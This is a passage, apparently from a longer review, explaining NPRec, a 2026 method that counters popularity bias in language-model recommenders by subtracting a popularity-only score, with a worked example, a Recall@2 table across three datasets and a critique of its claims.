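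Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Neutralizing Popularity Bias in LLM-based Recommendation via Counterfactual Reasoning Guidelines*, intervene before the model chooses. In their method, NPRec, a language model first turns many users' histories into short descriptions of taste, such as a liking for family themes. A smaller model then learns to score how well each description fits a given user and item. It calculates a second score from the item's popularity alone, with the information about the user and the item set to zero. NPRec ranks the descriptions by

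adjusted score = full score − β × popularity-only score

Suppose "1990s drama" has a full score of 0.8 and a popularity-only score of 0.7, while "dramas about overcoming adversity" has scores of 0.6 and 0.2. With β at 1, the adjusted scores are 0.1 and 0.4, so the more specific description ranks higher. The language model receives the best descriptions along with the user's history and picks from a list of candidate items. NPRec doesn't retrain the language model, and the descriptions also serve as explanations for the user.

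The subtraction resembles MACR's, and Li and colleagues also tune its strength separately for each dataset. They tested the method on lists of 20 items, two of which the user had chosen. The table shows Recall@2, which would be 0.10 for random guesses. The first four rows use GPT-3.5, which is old by 2026 standards, and SimpleX is an ordinary recommender with no correction for popularity.

| Method | MovieLens | Amazon CDs | Amazon books |
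|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.192 | 0.280 | 0.294 |
| Prompt for step-by-step reasoning | 0.243 | 0.315 | 0.305 |
| NPRec without the subtraction | 0.253 | 0.315 | 0.309 |
| NPRec | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.329 |
| DICE | 0.351 | 0.295 | 0.318 |
| SimpleX | 0.352 | 0.376 | 0.342 |

Without the subtraction, NPRec did about as well as prompting the model to reason step by step. The subtraction improved Recall greatly on MovieLens, slightly on books and hardly at all on CDs, possibly because language models are trained on far more text about famous films than about most albums, so there was more to correct for films. SimpleX had higher Recall than NPRec on all three datasets, but NPRec's first choice was correct more often on films and books.

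It is less clear how much NPRec reduces the popularity of the items the model recommends. With a smaller language model, Qwen3.5 4B, NPRec's recommendations were more popular on every dataset than those of two rival methods that retrain the model. The comparison did not include plain prompting, so it doesn't show how popular the recommendations would have been without correction.

Li and colleagues say NPRec separates user interests from conformity, but it mainly removes the language model's own tendency to favour what is widely discussed. They deliberately keep the influence of popularity on what users came across and chose. If the office worker's history contains three best-selling bicycles, NPRec treats them as evidence of personal taste, even if the worker bought them because of the sales figures.
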